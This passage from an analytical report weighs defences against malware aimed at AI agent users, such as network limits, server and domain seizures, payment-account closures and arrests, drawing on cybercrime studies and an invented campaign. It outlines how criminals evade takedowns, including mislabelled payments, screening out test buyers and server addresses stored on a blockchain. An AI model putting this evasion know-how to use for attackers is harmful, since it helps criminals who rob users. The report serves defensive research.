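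Network limits can stop a skill from fetching its malware and stop the malware from sending out what it finds. StepSecurity, which sells such limits for build systems, says that unrestricted outbound connections, stored secrets and unpinned versions recur in all 56 attacks it counted. A list of approved addresses that included GitHub would have let ClawHavoc's Windows download through but blocked both the delivery and the theft on Macs. *On dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025) argues that denying new code access to credentials and the network is a better answer to malicious packages than waiting. Denying access also works on malware that nobody has discovered, though it takes more effort to set up and breaks some legitimate tools.

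In the invented campaign from the first section, the attacker breaks even after 5.5 days. If half of the users isolated their agents so well that the malware found nothing, *s* would halve and the break-even time would double to 11 days. If limited keys and device-bound sessions also halved the value of what the malware took from everyone else, the break-even time would double again to 22 days.

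## Takedowns of servers, sellers and payment channels

Marketplace checks, short-lived keys and waiting periods each protect one site or one group of users. Police and technology companies can also go after suppliers that many attackers share, such as the developer of a rented infostealer or the firm that hosts its servers. How much a takedown disrupts attackers depends on how hard the supplier is to replace. A supplier is a chokepoint if it is both widely used and hard to replace, but many popular suppliers are easy to replace.

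### The banks behind email spam

In the classic study *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed spam from the advertisement to the payment. They gathered nearly 1 billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the sites and grouped them by the business behind them. The sites sold medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. The researchers then placed orders and worked with the bank that had issued their card to see where the money went. Only 13 banks received the money from the 76 purchases the researchers could trace. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the advertised goods, weighted by the volume of spam.

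A single Russian registrar, NauNet, had also registered almost 40% of the domain names. But a spammer could buy a new domain elsewhere for under $1, and thousands of companies offered hosting. Opening an account to take card payments took at least five days, even through a middleman, and few banks accepted such risky customers. The researchers kept ordering from the sellers for four months after the study and saw many of them change banks, but only one new bank appeared.

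Levchenko and colleagues measure the damage from a takedown as the cost of a replacement plus the income the criminal loses while getting it. The invented campaign from the first section takes in $600 a day, so replacing a $10 domain in an hour would cost it $35. Waiting five days for a new bank account would cost $3,000 before any fees, almost as much as the campaign's total outlay of $3,300.

### What happened when payment accounts closed

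In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tested the idea on real closures. Over two years they tried to place 676 orders with 25 sellers of medicines and 15 of pirated software, and 429 went through. From November 2011, brand owners also made test purchases and complained to the card networks, which could fine the seller's bank. The researchers obtained details of about 170 of these complaints. The table shows what happened to the researchers' next order after a seller stopped using a payment account.

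| Next order | 185 accounts without a complaint | 48 accounts with a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through another bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

The complaints mostly pushed sellers to another bank, and the share that stopped taking orders barely rose. But moving was expensive. Banks that accept risky sellers commonly hold back 10% of each seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days, and a seller whose account closes may never get that money. A seller with sales of $1 million a month could lose $300,000 to $600,000.

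The complaints had a much larger effect on software sellers than on medicine sellers. No further order succeeded after 6 of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 that did not. These numbers are small, but the sellers' messages support the finding. One participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that "All OEM affiliate programs have closed" (OEM is the trade's name for pirated software). A single software maker had complained about every seller and then about each new account they opened, so changing banks did little to help them. The complaints about medicines were less thorough, and those sellers were no more likely to disappear than sellers without complaints.

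Many sellers found ways around the complaints. Two software sellers kept their accounts by removing the complaining company's products, because only a brand's owner could complain about the sale of its products. Drug sellers began labelling their sales as cosmetics or groceries. They labelled close to 90% of transactions correctly in 2010 but mislabelled nearly 70% in the last two months of the study. Other sellers demanded photo ID to keep out test buyers, and an affiliate of one complained that only about 10% of orders were now being completed. A few sellers tried Bitcoin without success.

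### Why renting makes criminals dependent

*Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang et al., 2015) divides the criminal economy into profit centers, which take money from victims, and support centers, which sell services to other criminals. Infostealer rental is a support center. Specialization makes crime cheaper because one developer's work serves hundreds of customers, but those customers then depend on a business they don't control.

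Lumma's cheapest plan cost $250 a month, while its source code cost $20,000. If every rental service disappeared and the attacker in the invented campaign had to buy that code, the outlay would rise from $3,300 to about $23,000 and the break-even time from 5.5 days to 38. With OnyxC2's $6,000 code, the break-even time would be 15 days. Removing one service has a much smaller effect while its rivals still operate, especially on customers who already rent from more than one.

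Thomas and colleagues also compare two attempts to disrupt the trade in fake accounts. Twitter disabled several million fake accounts before merchants could sell them, but did nothing to make new ones harder to register, and the merchants were selling again within two weeks. Google restricted the cheap phone numbers that merchants used to verify new accounts, which raised the black-market price of Google accounts by 30–40%, according to Google (2015). A skill marketplace can delete malicious publishers' accounts, as Twitter did, but making new accounts harder to get, as Google did, would also raise the cost of replacing them.

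### Lumma after the seizures

In 2025 Lumma was the most popular infostealer on criminal markets. Microsoft found it on more than 394,000 Windows computers between 16 March and 16 May. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* describes how the company then used a US court order to seize or block about 2,300 domains. On 19 May the US Justice Department seized two of the sites where customers logged in. Lumma's operators announced three replacements the next day, and the government seized those the day after.

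Trend Micro's *Back to Business* summarises the account of the takedown that Lumma's main developer posted on a criminal forum. According to the developer, the main server was in a country where Western police couldn't confiscate it, but they got in through a flaw in its remote-management system and wiped its disks twice, including the backups. The developer said the police also replaced the login page with one that recorded customers' IP addresses and tried to use their webcams. The developer had an interest in making the police look underhanded, but the story was also unlikely to reassure customers.

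Replacing the 2,300 domains would cost less than $2,300 at the bulk price of under $1 each that Levchenko and colleagues cite. If Lumma still had the roughly 400 customers its developer claimed in 2023, and each paid the lowest rent, it earned more than that in a day.

Trend Micro saw Lumma's network growing again within weeks. The number of accounts it targeted among Trend Micro's customers fell only slightly in May and returned to its usual level in June and July. The thieves may have lost more than this suggests, because Trend Micro presumably still counts attempts in which the malware reaches a computer but can't contact its server, and the thieves earn nothing from those. If all thefts stopped for three weeks (a guess), Lumma's customers would have lost about 136,000 logs. Those would be worth $14,000 to $24,000 at Herley's 10 to 18 cents per infected machine, or about $1 million at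 $7.50 each, the amount a small seller needs to cover the rent.

Lumma's operators had hidden most of their servers behind Cloudflare, which businesses can hardly block because it carries traffic for a large share of the web. The seizures led them to rely more on Russian hosting companies, and a business can block an unfamiliar Russian data centre with few side effects.

A larger fall in Lumma's activity followed a leak of personal data. From late August 2025, somebody published the passport numbers, bank details and passwords of five people said to run Lumma, and in mid-September someone reportedly hijacked its Telegram accounts. Trend Micro's *Shifts in the Underground* reports that Lumma's activity fell sharply in September and that many customers moved to Vidar and StealC. Trend Micro hasn't verified that the five people were involved and notes that competitors may have been behind the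 leak. The timing doesn't prove that the leak caused the fall, but customers had good reason to leave a service that couldn't protect its own staff. Trend Micro saw activity rising again from the week of 20 October, about seven weeks after the decline began.

Losing Lumma probably didn't make infostealers more expensive. Rentals still started at about $250 a month in 2026, the same as Lumma's cheapest plan, and rival developers were advertising heavily to attract its customers.

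### Operation Endgame

Since then, police have tried to disrupt several suppliers at once. Operation Endgame is a series of international actions coordinated by Europol, the EU's police agency. Its June 2026 round targeted the malware networks SocGholish, Amadey and StealC. *Global Cyber Strike Disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC Malware Networks* (Albanian Daily News, 2026) carries Europol's announcement, which lists 326 servers, 142 domains and up to 27 million recovered logins. *Wie Ermittler mithilfe von KI 200 Server von Cyberkriminellen lahmlegen konnten* (Schurter, 2026) reports that AI helped investigators and Microsoft disable more than 200 servers.

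On 12 November, less than five months later, police in nine countries again acted against Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC. The operation involved 235 servers (Zorz, 2026, *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins*) and exposed 6.4 million stolen logins (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). Europol announced no arrests, according to VPNLab.io's *Europol takes down Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC*.

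StealC's reappearance on the list means either its operators had rebuilt or the June round missed some of their servers. In August, Anthropic also named StealC among the malware used to steal Claude sessions, though some of those infections may predate the June round.

The three June targets did different jobs. SocGholish spreads malware through hacked websites, some of which police also cleaned, according to *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Amadey installs other criminals' malware for a fee, and StealC steals the data. Taking down all three disrupts anyone who used them together, but leaves rivals operating at every stage. Neither round's named targets included Vidar, the other main service that Lumma's customers moved to. The successful campaign against pirated software, by contrast, went after every seller of the same product.

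Disrupting one supplier can hurt others that depend on the same customers. Activity of the Amadey loader fell along with that of the Lumma infostealer in September 2025, because fewer people were paying to have infostealers installed.

The June round may have hurt criminals most by restricting their money. Police identified and flagged cryptocurrency worth more than €41 million ($47 million), which Europol says restricts its use. Replacing all 326 servers, at an assumed $100 each, would cost $32,600, less than a thousandth of that sum. The flagged amount is also far more than a rental business is likely to earn. Four hundred customers paying $250 a month would take 39 years to pay $47 million, so much of it probably came from ransomware or direct theft. Europol's announcement doesn't name the owners, and they lose the flagged money only if they can't find someone willing to take it.

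Police can also use recovered logins to lower *v*, the value of each theft, because a stolen password loses its value once its owner changes it. They passed data on CastleRAT's victims to services such as Have I Been Pwned, which alert people whose details have leaked. This lowers the value even of logs that thieves have already sold.

### How long the effects last

The table compares how long different criminals took to recover. The first three cases come from Thomas and colleagues' survey.

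| Target | What defenders did | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| McColo, a hosting company used by spammers (2008) | Other networks cut it off, and spam fell by over 35% | About 5 months |
| MegaD, a network of infected computers | Took down its control servers | Within a month |
| Fake Twitter accounts | Disabled several million | 2 weeks |
| Lumma (May 2025) | Seized domains and reportedly wiped the main server | 1 to 2 months |
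| Sellers of pirated software (from November 2011) | Got their payment accounts closed repeatedly | Orders went through again after 10 of 16 closures, but not after the other 6 |

Researchers are more likely to write about large cases, so these are not a random sample. Of these campaigns, only the one against payments seems to have put some of its targets out of business. It was the only one in which defenders kept closing each replacement.

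There is some similar evidence on DDoS-for-hire services, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Thomas and colleagues cite prices as low as $10 a month, and leaked records from one service show that more than 300 customers bought 48,000 attacks. In *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, Park (2016) measured an effort to undermine the payment system these services used. The effort limited what the sellers could do and made accepting payments riskier. The sellers were vulnerable because they needed many casual customers, who want an easy way to pay. At $10 a month, 300 customers bring in only $3,000, so a frozen account can cost a seller a month's income.

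### Thieves who don't need a bank

Spam sellers needed banks because their customers paid by credit card. A thief who empties a crypto wallet has no customers and therefore no merchant account to close. Criminals who rent infostealers or buy logs are used to paying in cryptocurrency, unlike the customers of the software sellers who tried Bitcoin. The best evidence for takedowns therefore applies poorly to the most profitable attacks on agent users.

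Cutting off payment accounts works better against people who sell access to AI models, because they need ordinary customers. Silver.inc, for example, took PayPal as well as cryptocurrency. An AI company could copy the brand owners by buying a few dollars' worth of access, sending a distinctive request, finding that request in its own records and canceling the account it came through. The reseller could replace a stolen key within minutes, but the purchase would also identify the payment account, which takes longer to replace. Resellers would presumably learn to screen out test buyers, as the drug sellers did, and lose some real customers. Customers of groups like Storm-2139, which sell access without safeguards, may be more willing to pay in cryptocurrency.

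Several schemes, such as ShadyPanda's early extensions and the skill money-radar, also depend on commissions from legitimate businesses. The company paying the commission usually does so weeks after the sale, so, like a bank that holds back part of a seller's revenue, it has time to notice the scheme and refuse to pay.

Most thieves who steal cryptocurrency eventually want ordinary money, and for that they usually need an exchange. As Thomas and colleagues point out, Bitcoin has no central payment company to pressure, so exchanges are the only point of control. Exchanges in many countries must check customers' identities and report large transfers. If these rules forced the thief in the invented campaign to use a broker who takes 30% of the stolen money, the break-even time would rise from 5.5 days to just under 8, but the attack would still be profitable.

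Stablecoins, cryptocurrencies that track the value of the dollar, are easier to control because the issuing company can usually freeze coins at a particular address. The issuer has to act before the thief does, and a thief can swap stablecoins within minutes for ether, which no company can freeze. Freezing therefore works better against criminals' savings than against newly stolen money. TeamPCP offered its $1,000 prize in Monero, which conceals who paid whom, so police would find it much harder to flag the money.

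The closest precedent is Liberty Reserve, a digital currency through which criminals allegedly laundered $6 billion before the US government shut it down. Its users moved to other services but lost the money in their accounts. Thomas and colleagues wrote two years later that no single service had since grown as large among criminals.

### Servers and commands that are hard to remove

Some malware looks up its server's address on a blockchain, the public record behind a cryptocurrency. The attacker pays a small fee to write the address there, and nobody can delete it because thousands of machines hold copies. If police seize the server, the attacker writes a new address and every infected computer finds it. In the invented campaign, switching servers within an hour would cost $25 in lost income plus the price of the new server, whereas losing the only server on the fourth day would cost $900.

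The server itself is still vulnerable to takedown, and the malware must contact a public gateway to read the blockchain. A company whose agents don't need cryptocurrency can block those gateways, which would stop this method without help from police.

The ClawHavoc attackers' shared server kept running for months after researchers exposed it. Closing its host, OmegaTech, would probably push OmegaTech's customers elsewhere within days or weeks, much as spammers could easily have left NauNet. The closure would still hurt criminals whose published skills contain a fixed server address, because they would have to upload new skills and build an audience again.

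### Arrests

Thomas and colleagues consider arrests potentially the most lasting remedy, but rare. In 2013 Russian police arrested the alleged developer of Blackhole, a kit for infecting visitors to hacked websites. About 30% of such sites had been using it, and rival kits soon took its place. Arresting a developer also doesn't remove code that is already public. TeamPCP's worm was publicly available by the time Australian police charged two alleged members.

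Many developers are also beyond the reach of law enforcement. Microsoft says that Lumma's main developer is based in Russia and has operated openly. Publishing suspects' names is a cheaper alternative, and it seems to have damaged trust in both Lumma and Storm-2139. Wrong names can harm innocent people, though, and police and companies have to be more careful about this than criminal rivals do.

The same risk of arrest deters small criminals more than large ones. Suppose the chance of arrest is 1% a month. Someone who earns $100,000 a month, roughly what 400 infostealer rentals would bring in, should stop only if prison would be worse than losing $10 million. Someone who rents an infostealer and earns $1,000 a month should stop if prison would be worse than losing $100,000. Police have concentrated on developers and their servers, so most renters probably face a risk far below 1%. Police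 could change that by using the records on a seized server, including customers' payments and internet addresses, to charge even a few dozen renters.
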